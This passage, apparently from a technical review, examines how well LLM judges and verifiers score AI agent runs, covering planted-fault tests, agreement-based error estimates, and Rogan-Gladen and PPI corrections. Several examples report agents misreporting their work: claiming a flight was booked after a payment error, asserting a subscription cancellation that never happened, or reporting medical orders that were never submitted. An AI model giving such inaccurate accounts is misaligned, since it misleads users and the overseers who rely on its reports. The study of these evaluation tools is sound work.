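The most important difference between the studies is what they count as the truth. Rosset and colleagues' annotators saw the same recording as the verifier. If an agent's change never reached the website's database and no screenshot revealed this, the annotators and the verifier would probably both have passed the run, and the test would have counted that as agreement. Advani's labels come from the system itself, so they include failures that don't show in the conversation.

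Advani's test also contains only the hardest failures, since it leaves out the easily rejected runs in which the agent admitted that it couldn't complete the task. Rosset and colleagues' false positive rate covers failures of every kind, including runs in which the agent stopped at a login wall and reported it. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* was also tested on failures of every kind, and it did much better than Advani's judges on retail runs but no better on airline runs.

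The judges also worked differently. The Universal Verifier checks the agent's claims against the screenshots, while Advani's judges made one call per run. The verifier also applies a strict standard that rejects about three in ten successful runs, whereas AUROC measures how well a judge separates successful runs from failed ones across all possible standards.

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that access to the system helps with such failures. Their verifier VeriCUA, which can inspect files and databases after a run, wrongly accepted 7.7% of failed phone runs, while a judge that used the same model but was given only screenshots accepted 15.4%. On desktop tasks, the rates were 13.9% and 27.9%. These figures count VeriCUA's abstentions as rejections, but on phones it also accepted more of the true successes (87.9% against 69.7%), so extra caution can't explain the improvement there. The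 most useful next test would be to run the Universal Verifier on Advani's customer service runs, because it would show how many of these failures careful reading can catch without access to the database.

### Tuning a rubric on labelled runs

A developer who has some labelled runs can use them to improve the judge's instructions. Quinn and colleagues did this in August 2026 with a method called RubricForge. It starts with a generic rubric, which a judge uses to score a few labelled runs. A language model then reads the runs that the judge got wrong, along with their correct labels, and rewrites the rubric. The method keeps the version whose scores best match the labels on a separate set of runs.

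For τ-bench, the final rubric has five criteria, such as whether the agent fulfilled the request with the user's explicit confirmation. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was both the agent and the judge. The test used 62 new runs, 10 of which had succeeded.

| Judge | Successes accepted (of 10) | Failures accepted (of 52) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 2 | 9 | 72.6% |
| RubricForge | 2 | 6 | 77.4% |
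| Generic rubric with four labelled examples | 3 | 17 | 61.3% |
| Reject every run | 0 | 0 | 83.9% |

Quinn and colleagues argue that overall agreement hides the benefit of the tuned rubric. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the first two judges, but report that RubricForge let failed runs pass "roughly half as often". The number of such runs actually fell from 9 to 6, a reduction of one third.

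Both results come from the same three runs, the only ones on which the two judges disagreed. All three were airline runs in which the agent made confident claims that the record didn't support. In one, the booking system returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. RubricForge rejected all three, which is encouraging, but a different sample of 62 runs might have contained none like them. Quinn and colleagues used a significance test that counts only the runs on which two judges disagree. With three such runs, the p-value can't be lower than 0.25, so the difference could not have been significant. On a second benchmark, a simulated shop, the two judges wrongly passed 22 and 23 of 47 failures.

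A judge can also easily achieve a low false positive rate by rejecting most runs. With each rubric, the judge rejected eight of the ten successful runs, and Youden's J was only 0.08 for RubricForge and 0.03 for the generic rubric. Rejecting every run would have produced no false positives and higher accuracy than either rubric.

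## Can a scorer be tested when no run has been labelled?

Nearly every error rate in the last section came from comparing a scorer with human verdicts or with a program that checks the final state. An evaluator who has neither can build runs that are correct or faulty by design and see which ones the scorer rejects, but this helps only if the artificial faults resemble real ones. The evaluator can also have several judges score the same runs and estimate each judge's error rate from how often they agree, which works only if the judges don't make the same mistakes.

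### Planting one fault in a correct run

In the refund desk that Mohammadi built, an automatic test confirms that each run of a fixed script follows every rule and ends correctly. To create a faulty run, a program changes one step in the script's list of calls and replays the list in a fresh copy of the desk, so every tool response in the faulty run is genuine. For example, if the changed call requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist, the record contains the system's actual error message.

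The test set has 100 correct runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. Four of the faults leave the agent's final reply unchanged. In one of the other two, the agent stops early and sends a holding message instead, and in the other, it adds a promise that nothing in the record supports.

Tests with planted faults often report recall, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags. But a judge that flags everything has perfect recall. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run $\tau_i$ with the correct run $\tau_i^0$ it was made from. With $f = 1$ when the judge flags a run and 0 otherwise, the paired discrimination over $n$ pairs is

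$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(\tau_i) - f(\tau_i^0)\big]$$

The measure is the scorer's flag rate on the faulty runs minus its flag rate on their originals. If every faulty run counts as a failure, this difference equals Youden's J measured on matched runs.

Mohammadi used the same 14-billion-parameter model as two different judges. The reply-only judge read the customer's request and the final reply, while the step-checking judge read the whole record and had to check each step against the procedure.

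| Planted fault | Reply-only judge flags | Its paired discrimination | Step-checking judge flags | Its paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order twice, never reads the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
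| Stops before acting | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The reply-only judge flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with the first four faults, but it can't have detected any of those faults. As with the skipped eligibility check described earlier, it receives the same text for the faulty run as for the correct one, so it flags both or neither. Apart from random variation, the paired discrimination must be zero for any model given only this text, however capable it is.

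The recall figures differ because the judge flagged some kinds of correct reply more often than others, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. An agent can skip the check before a refund only when a refund is due, so the program had to plant this fault in the kind of reply that the judge often flagged even when it was correct. When Mohammadi reran the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

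Sorting the faults by severity doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of the others, but these rates overstate how well it detects faults, because it also flagged some of the originals. Subtracting the flag rates on the originals leaves 39 and 5 percentage points. All of the 39 points come from runs in which the agent stopped early.

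A further experiment tested whether the step-checking judge did better because it was given more information or because it had different instructions. When the model was given every step but told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on the first four faults was 0.69. It flagged every refund that was unauthorised or made without the check, but only 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. When it was told to check each step but given only the reply, its discrimination was practically zero. So the judge needs the record of steps to detect these faults, and the instructions affect how many it reports.

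Mohammadi also tried a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model as a step-checking judge. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave a recall of 99% and a paired discrimination of about −0.01.

### Invented promises

The step-checking judge was weak at checking the reply itself. To create an invented promise, the program added one of four fixed sentences to the reply. The judge flagged the sentence about a €10 voucher all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. In one run it missed, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled the customer's subscription, but the record contained no cancellation. The judge found all six steps in order and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

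Asking the judge three times and taking the majority verdict didn't help. The majority verdict missed 42 of the 50 promises, and in 32 of those cases the judge didn't flag the run in any of its three answers.

The overall figure of 18% mostly reflects how often the program picked the voucher sentence, so it is weak evidence about invented promises in general. The model was also a small one from 2024. Still, a judge that had just checked six steps without error passed a reply promising a courier nobody had ordered, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a judge that checks the steps also checks the reply. The Universal Verifier explicitly checks the agent's claims against the evidence, which seems safer.

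### The same test on health records

Mohammadi's correct runs came from a script, and runs from real agents are less tidy. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) used the same method with agents that read patient records and place medical orders. Of the 193 correct runs, 137 came from real agents and had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter set of rules. Ghafouri's program turned these into 416 faulty runs, with faults such as choosing the wrong patient, multiplying a dose by ten or leaving out a required laboratory test. It also made 60 harmless edits, such as rearranging the fields of an order, to check that the judges weren't reacting to the editing itself, and these edits had little effect.

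Six judges with downloadable weights scored all the runs. The table shows their average results when told to check each step.

| What the judge sees besides the task and final answer | Discrimination, answer unchanged | Discrimination, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Tool calls and the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
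| All of these and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Here the judges could not detect faults from the answer alone, even when the fault had changed the answer. A misreported laboratory value looks plausible to a reader who can't see the real one. The system's responses helped most with misreported values, raising discrimination by 0.64.

Adding the agent's reasoning lowered it again by 0.18, to 0.45, which made misreported values the hardest fault to detect. In nine of the 40 explanations for passing a run that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. Clearer instructions about what counts as a failure might fix those cases, but a judge that never noticed the contradiction would need better evidence or a better model.

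Planted faults can test checking programs as well as judges. The benchmark's grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory test.

### Altering a reference solution

In the same way, a developer can test a verifier that compares runs with a known solution. *ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes a simulated phone with apps for email, messages and a calendar. For each task, an annotator has written down the actions that solve it, except those that only read information. The verifier first checks that the agent used each tool the right number of times, then tries to match each of the annotator's actions to one of the agent's. Details such as which email the agent answered must be identical, but a language model judges whether the text of a message is equivalent. The verifier also checks that the actions happened in an acceptable order and,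 where timing matters, at the right time.

The developers tested the verifier by altering the reference actions so that they knew whether each altered version should pass. For instance, a reworded email should still pass, but an email to the wrong person should fail. These tests need no annotation beyond the reference solution and are quick to repeat after every change to the verifier. However, *ARE* acknowledges that the tests catch only behaviour the developers anticipated, and that the altered runs may not resemble a real agent's.

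The developers therefore labelled 450 real runs by hand. The verifier had a precision of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.95. A plain judge had a precision of 0.53 and a sensitivity of 0.83. It used the same language model and received the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt. Since both had the criteria, the difference probably comes from the verifier checking each action separately and using exact comparisons where possible.

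The high precision depends on having reference actions, so it doesn't apply to requests that nobody has solved in advance. The verifier also accepts only one set of actions as correct. It fails an agent that sends a message through a different app from the one in the reference, even if the message arrives. The human labellers recorded the verdict that the verifier was supposed to give, so they may have marked some of these runs as failures too.

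### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 refund requests to see which faults occurred when none were planted. A rule checker found faults in 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped before finishing. The test set's even mix of six faults was therefore very different from what this agent produced. But the checker can't detect invented promises or repeated lookups, so some runs may have had those faults too.

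| | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 13 runs with a fault | 11 | 6 |
| Flagged, of 47 runs that passed the rules | 18 | 4 |
| Difference in flag rates | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The step-checking judge had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops in a comparable test, but it flagged only 6 of these 13. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded as if the issue had been resolved. The planting program never produced such a run, because its early stops always ended with the same holding message. The step-checking judge was far better than the reply-only judge on the planted faults, but here the two separated faulty runs from the rest about equally well. With 13 faults and an imperfect checker, this is weak evidence about the judges, but it shows that a judge's score on planted faults may be a poor guide to how well it detects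 real ones.

The planting also makes some faults look artificial. In 75 of the faulty runs, the agent refunded the full price but the reply still stated the smaller authorised amount, because the program hadn't edited the reply. In all 20 of its refund replies, the real agent stated the amount it had refunded. A judge that reads the steps can use the mismatch as an extra clue that a real run wouldn't provide.

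Ghafouri's results are somewhat more encouraging about the kinds of fault, because the most common ones in unaltered agent runs resemble those in the planted set. Of 1,260 such runs, 25% broke at least one rule, most often through missing laboratory tests, incorrect orders and actions that the agent reported but never submitted. But of the 587 runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted, the rules flagged only nine, all for a missing test. Ghafouri hasn't yet tested the judges on natural errors.

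Planted faults are therefore better at exposing a weakness than at ruling one out, because a judge that catches all of them may still miss faults that arise on their own. A judge that misses a tenfold overdose in a short, tidy run has a problem whatever real runs look like. One of Ghafouri's judges, a model trained on medical text, missed four of nine.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

The other approach uses unaltered runs. Suppose three judges score 1,000 runs, and two of them nearly always agree while the third often disagrees with them. If each judge is right more often than not and their mistakes are unrelated, the third is probably the least accurate. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) turned this intuition into a method for estimating observers' error rates from patient records when the true answer isn't available.

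The method is a latent class model, in which each case belongs to an unobserved class, here the true outcome of a run. The algorithm starts with a guess about every run, such as the majority verdict. It estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity as if the guesses were correct, then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each run succeeded, giving more weight to the judges that seem more accurate. It repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

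The results are meaningful only if the judges are conditionally independent. This means that among runs that truly succeeded, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's, and the same holds among runs that truly failed. The judges can still agree often, but only because they are responding to the same true outcome.

### Why two judges are too few

Even if the judges are conditionally independent, two are generally not enough. In the following invented example, all judges have the same error rates.

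| True success rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Each judge accepts | Two given judges both accept | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 50% | 29% | 19.7% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% | 29% | 18.5% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 50% | 29% | 17.3% |

If two judges each accept half of the runs and jointly accept 29%, those figures fit a true success rate of 20%, 50% or 80% equally well. Two judges provide three facts (two acceptance rates and one rate of joint acceptance), but there are five unknowns: the true success rate and two error rates per judge.

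A third judge distinguishes the three cases. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give a short derivation. Let $Y$ be 1 for a true success and 0 for a failure, $\theta$ the true success rate, $\hat{Y}_j$ the verdict of judge $j$, $p_j$ the share of runs it accepts and $J_j$ its Youden's J. Then

$$\hat{Y}_j - p_j = J_j\,(Y - \theta) + \varepsilon_j$$

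where $\varepsilon_j$ is random error that averages zero among both successes and failures. Now multiply these deviations for two judges, or for all three, and average over the runs. If the judges are conditionally independent, every term that contains an $\varepsilon$ averages out, which leaves

$$c_{jk} = \theta(1-\theta)J_jJ_k, \qquad T = \theta(1-\theta)(1-2\theta)J_1J_2J_3$$

The evaluator can calculate the three values of $c_{jk}$ and the single value of $T$ from the verdicts alone. The unknown accuracies cancel in the ratio

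$$r = \frac{T^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}} = \frac{(1-2\theta)^2}{\theta(1-\theta)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta(1-\theta) = \frac{1}{r+4}$$

In the first row of the table, each $c_{jk}$ is 0.04 and $T$ is 0.012. This gives $r = 2.25$ and $\theta(1-\theta) = 0.16$, so the true success rate is either 20% or 80%. Because $T$ is positive, the success rate must be below one half, so it is 20%. The equations then give each judge a $J$ of 0.5 and a false positive rate of $p_j - \theta J_j = 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, as in the table.

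The calculation assumes that every judge has a positive J. If all three were wrong more often than right, the same verdicts would fit equally well with successes and failures swapped, and the data could not show which version was correct. The method also needs many runs. The true success rates in the table range from 20% to 80%, but the share of runs that all three judges accept changes by only 2.4 percentage points, which chance can easily produce in a sample of 100 runs.

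Two judges can be enough if they score two groups of runs with different success rates. Hui and Walter (1980) showed this for medical tests applied to two populations, in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*. The second group adds three facts but only one unknown, its success rate, which makes six facts and six unknowns in total. The method assumes that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, as *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) points out. An evaluator could use easy and hard tasks as the two groups, but a judge may well make more mistakes on the hard ones.

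### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language model judges are unlikely to be conditionally independent. As an extreme case, suppose three judges always give the same verdict because they all rely on the agent's closing message. They accept 47% of the runs, although only 40% succeeded. Because the equations treat perfect agreement as perfect accuracy, the equations give each judge a J of 1 and estimate the true success rate at 47%.

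If only two of the three judges share mistakes, both look more accurate than they are. The third looks less accurate because it disagrees with them, even if it is right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven companies had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the panel is worth about

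$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. By this formula, no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of answers right, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, though it did slightly better than the vote on another set of items.

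Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the 100 people often disagreed too. But even on items where at least 80% of them agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. A newer method from Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, needs fewer items than Dawid and Skene's method when judges give graded scores, but it still assumes that their ratings are independent once the item's quality is fixed.

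The more limited evidence on agent runs suggests the same problem. Ghafouri's best single judge had a paired discrimination of 0.81, and combining all six judges raised it only to about 0.85 because they mostly missed the same faults. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of judges on AgentRewardBench that grouped runs with the same true outcome and similar length. Within each group, the verdicts of conditionally independent judges would be unrelated, but the measured dependence was between 0.41 and 0.70. One pair of judges used the same underlying model, which may explain some of the dependence.

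Ameur and colleagues then simulated three judges and gradually increased their tendency to err together. As this dependence rose to 0.23, the label-free estimate's average error grew from 0.85 to 3.4 percentage points, while a method that has humans label a random 10% of the runs stayed within 1 point. An error of 3.4 points would be acceptable for a rough estimate but could reverse the order of two similar agents. If the simulation's dependence scale is comparable with the one used to measure real judges, real judges err together much more than the simulated ones did, and the error could be considerably larger.

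### Allowing for dependence

Asking one model repeatedly is easier than assembling a panel, but its answers are even less independent than a panel's. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models each judge ten times whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts from the same model were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones.

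A latent class model badly underestimates a judge's error if it wrongly assumes that repeated verdicts err independently. If a judge erred independently 20% of the time, ten verdicts on a good answer would usually include at least one rejection. In practice, a language model judge tends to give the same verdict all ten times, right or wrong, and the latent class model treats this consistency as accuracy. It underestimated the sum of the judge's false positive and false negative rates in all 42 combinations of judge model, prompt and question set, by a median of 0.31.

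Zhang and Martinez corrected for this by adding one parameter for how strongly verdicts on the same item resemble one another. An evaluator generally needs at least five verdicts per item to estimate it. On the balanced set, the corrected model's 95% intervals for the false positive rate contained the true value in 90% of cases, compared with none for the uncorrected model, but they were about twelve times as wide. In simulations where the correlation was 0.9, near the top of the range they had measured, the corrected model still estimated a total error of only about 0.06 when the true value was 0.25.

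The correction also works well only for good judges. The estimated probabilities ranked correct answers above incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.96 when a judge's J was above 0.8, but only 0.48, no better than guessing, when J was below 0.2. An evaluator can't confirm from the verdicts alone that J is high, or even positive, so they need a few human labels to find out whether they can trust the label-free method.

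Ameur and colleagues suggest reporting a range that allows for a stated amount of dependence between judges. In one simulated example, the true success rate was 52.5% and the estimate that assumed independence was 50.2%. Allowing for the full dependence in the simulation gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, and allowing for half of it gave 45.7% to 54.7%. Both ranges included the true rate. The evaluator can't estimate the right allowance from the same three judges' verdicts, so it has to come from human labels, tests with altered runs or a limit chosen in advance. Altering runs by planting faults would avoid the need for annotators, but judges may share mistakes on real runs that the planted faults don't provoke.

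## Can proxy scores give a true success rate or a correct ranking?

A judge that scores many individual runs incorrectly can still give the right success rate or ranking if its mistakes cancel out, but whether they do depends on the agent as well as the judge. Human labels on a small sample of runs can correct the result. The sample has to come from the agent being evaluated, because correcting its estimate with error rates measured on another agent can make the estimate worse.

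### Why a judged success rate is biased

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share $\theta$ of its runs. The judge accepts a share $q_1$ of these successes, which adds $q_1\theta$ to the judged success rate $p$. It also accepts a share $1-q_0$ of the failures, which adds $(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$. The sum is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) = (1-q_0) + J\theta$$

where $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$ is Youden's J. An agent that always fails still gets a judged rate of $1-q_0$, and each extra point of true success adds only $J$ points to it.

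The judged success rate equals the true rate only when the judge accepts as many failures as it rejects successes, which happens at a true rate of $\theta = (1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, which is right only at a true rate of 75%. It overrates agents below that rate and underrates those above it. Judging more runs doesn't help, because the estimate converges on the wrong rate. When Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 verdicts from this judge, the usual 95% confidence interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate.

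A biased judge can still rank agents correctly. If its error rates are the same for both agents, subtracting one judged success rate from the other cancels the constant $1-q_0$ and leaves $J$ times the true gap. With $J = 0.60$, a true lead of 5 points shrinks to 3, which has the right sign but is harder to distinguish from chance.

### A judge that reverses two agents

The ranking can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between the agents. In the invented example below, agents A and B each attempt the same 1,000 tasks.

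| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 45% |
| Sensitivity on this agent's runs | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Specificity on this agent's runs | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Successes accepted | 400 of 500 | 405 of 450 |
| Failures accepted | 100 of 500 | 165 of 550 |
| Judged success rate | 50% | 57% |

The judge is more lenient with B, accepting a larger share of both its successes and its failures, perhaps because B describes its work more confidently. A's true success rate is 5 points higher than B's, but its judged rate is 7 points lower. If the judge had treated B as it treats A, B's judged rate would have been 3 points below A's, so the extra leniency adds 10 points to B's judged rate.

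The judge wrongly accepts 100 of A's runs and wrongly rejects another 100, so A's judged success rate is exactly right. Someone who compared only A's judged and true rates would conclude that the judge was unbiased.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

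$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For agent B, this is $(0.57 + 0.70 - 1)/0.60$, or 45%, which is correct. The same calculation with A's own figures gives 50%, so the ranking is correct again.

The correction requires enough labelled successes to estimate $q_1$ and enough labelled failures to estimate $q_0$. The labelled runs don't need the same success rate as the agent's other runs. Lee and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage, because evaluators often collect labelled runs in advance, and the agent they want to measure may have a much higher or lower success rate than those runs.

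Measuring a judge's error rates on one agent and reusing them for another can make a comparison worse. If we correct B's judged rate with A's error rates, we get $(0.57 + 0.80 - 1)/0.60$, or 62%, which increases B's apparent lead from 7 points to about 12.

Ameur and colleagues derive the size of this error, which they call transport bias, for any pair of agents. In the notation of the example, it is

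$$\frac{\theta_B\,(q_1^B - q_1^A) + (1-\theta_B)(q_0^A - q_0^B)}{J^A} = \frac{0.45 \times 0.10 + 0.55 \times 0.10}{0.60} \approx 0.17$$

The numerator is the extra share of B's runs that the judge accepts because it is more lenient with B. The correction treats these extra acceptances as real successes, and dividing by J magnifies their effect. B ranks above A whenever the resulting bias in B's favour is larger than A's true lead.

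The example also shows that two agents with the same J may need different corrections. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends checking whether J differs between the compared models before sharing error rates, but warns that a small difference doesn't make sharing safe. In the example, the difference in J is zero because B's higher sensitivity offsets its lower specificity, but these two differences add up in the bias formula. An evaluator should therefore compare the agents' sensitivity and specificity separately.

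### Prediction-powered estimates

Another method takes a random sample of the agent's own runs, has people label them, and measures how far the judge's verdicts are off on average. This is prediction-powered inference, or PPI. If $p$ is the judged rate on the unlabelled runs, $\bar{y}$ the share of labelled runs that people passed and $\bar{z}$ the share of the same labelled runs that the judge accepted, the estimate is

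$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = p + (\bar{y} - \bar{z})$$

Suppose people label 200 more runs by agent B and find that 48% succeeded, slightly above the agent's true rate of 45%. The judge accepts 59% of these runs and 57% of the unlabelled ones. It overrates the labelled runs by 11 points, so subtracting 11 points from 57% gives an estimate of 46%. This is closer to the true rate than the 48% from the labels alone, because the judge's higher acceptance rate on the labelled runs suggests that the sample contained more successes than average.

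A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(p - \bar{z})$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge. For $n$ unlabelled and $m$ labelled runs, the weight that gives the smallest random error is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{n}{n+m} \cdot \frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J}{p(1-p)}$$

For agent B with 1,000 unlabelled runs, this is about 0.5, and the estimate becomes 47%. Plain PPI came closer in this sample, but PPI++ has a smaller error on average.

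A fall in J affects the methods very differently. The next table shows each method's margin of error for an agent that succeeds 45% of the time, with 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled runs. The last column is for a much weaker judge, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60.

| Method | Labels it needs | 95% margin, J = 0.60 | 95% margin, J = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | Random sample of this agent's runs | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
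| Rogan–Gladen | Successes and failures with the same error rates | ±10.5 points | ±37 points |
| PPI | Random sample of this agent's runs | ±6.9 points | ±9.3 points |
| PPI++ | Random sample of this agent's runs | ±5.8 points | ±6.8 points |

Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so noise in the judged rate or the error rates affects the estimate more as J shrinks. It also uses the labels only to measure the judge, not to estimate the agent's success rate directly. In PPI++, the best weight on the judge's scores falls towards zero along with J, so with a useless judge the estimate is roughly what the labels alone would give.

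The example isn't unusual. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, plain PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on users' preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, with 10% of the data labelled. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, which makes the Rogan–Gladen intervals almost uninformative.

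Lee and colleagues find that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs a J above about 0.71 for Rogan–Gladen to beat using the same number of labels directly, even with unlimited judged runs. None of the seven judges they placed on this scale was good enough on chatbot comparisons, although a judge on an easier set was.

Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because PPI becomes biased when the labelled runs have a different success rate from the rest. They are right that an old agent's labels can't simply go into the PPI formula for a new agent, but Rogan–Gladen avoids bias only if the judge makes the same errors on both agents. If an evaluator can label a random sample of the new agent's runs, neither assumption is needed, and PPI++ is the better choice. If PPI++ has to use another agent's labels, only a weight of $1/J$ can remove the bias, and *Bias and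 Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that PPI++ with this weight becomes Rogan–Gladen.

### Borrowed error rates on real data

The same paper, from May 2026, gives a real case of reversed comparisons, though with answers to exam questions rather than agent runs. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two larger models judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing which letter the small model had chosen. To imitate a company that has labels only for its current model, the paper corrected both small models' scores using the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers.

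| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Biology, judge 1 | Biology, judge 2 | Maths, judge 1 | Maths, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Judged rates, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| PPI++, same number of labels split between them | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

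Judge 1 is Mistral Large, judge 2 is Gemma 4 31B, and all figures are in percentage points. Gemma was better at biology, but both judges scored it much lower. The borrowed correction multiplied the error in the biology gap by about 2.2 for judge 1 and 1.6 for judge 2. None of the 95% intervals for the uncorrected or borrowed estimates included zero, so each comparison looked conclusive.

In biology there was a clear warning, because the judges accepted about 75% of Gemma's correct answers but at least 98% of Qwen's, and J was only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma. In maths the difference in J could have been due to chance, but the borrowed correction still turned a practical tie into a clear win for Qwen.

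PPI++ got the direction right in biology but overstated Gemma's lead by about 10 points. Because J was so low, it relied almost entirely on the labelled questions. The paper split the questions at random only once, so the overstatement may be due to an unlucky sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using each model's own error rates, avoided the confident reversal, but its interval for judge 1 ran from −64 to +53 points.

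*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) finds the same problem with real agents. Li compared 20 pairs of versions of a coding agent on 250 software issues, using each project's own tests as the reference. Three judges saw only the code changes. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's error rates differed enough between the two versions to detectably distort the comparison. In eight cases, the judge's verdicts alone seemed to establish an improvement that the tests could not establish. The judges still ranked the agents roughly correctly overall, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, so correlations this high guarantee little about a comparison of two similar versions.

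Correcting the new version with the old version's error rates raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Much of this increase probably comes from low J, because the correction divides by J.

On the same task, the judges were also more likely to accept a failed code change if it came from a more capable agent, presumably because better agents write more plausible failures. Li found the same pattern with eight configurations of a different coding agent, OpenHands. If error rates measured on an old version are used to estimate the success rate of a more capable successor, the estimate would therefore tend to be too high, unless the judge also became worse at recognising the new version's successes.

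In customer service tasks, one judge reversed the order of two agents that were nine points apart on the benchmark, because it penalised a procedural habit that does not affect the benchmark's reward. A company that cares about procedure might prefer the judge's ranking.

### Long runs and different agents

A judge's error rates can differ between agents even if it isn't biased for or against either agent's style. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of the verdicts in AgentRewardBench, the collection of expert-labelled web runs. The analysis sorted the runs into thirds by length and measured how many true successes each judge accepted.

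| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third | Sensitivity, longest third |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' judge | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.48 |

Length may not be the cause, since long runs also tend to involve harder tasks. The cause hardly matters for estimating a success rate, though, because the judge's sensitivity can still differ between agents. Suppose 90% of one agent's successes are short, compared with half of another's. Given the GPT-4o judge's figures for short and long runs, its sensitivity would be 0.83 for the first agent and 0.62 for the second. When the analysis corrected each agent's success rate using error rates from the other agents, the results ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low.

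Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote helps only where the judge is usually right, just as voting among an agent's own attempts helps only where the agent is usually right. Majority voting can therefore widen the difference between agents.

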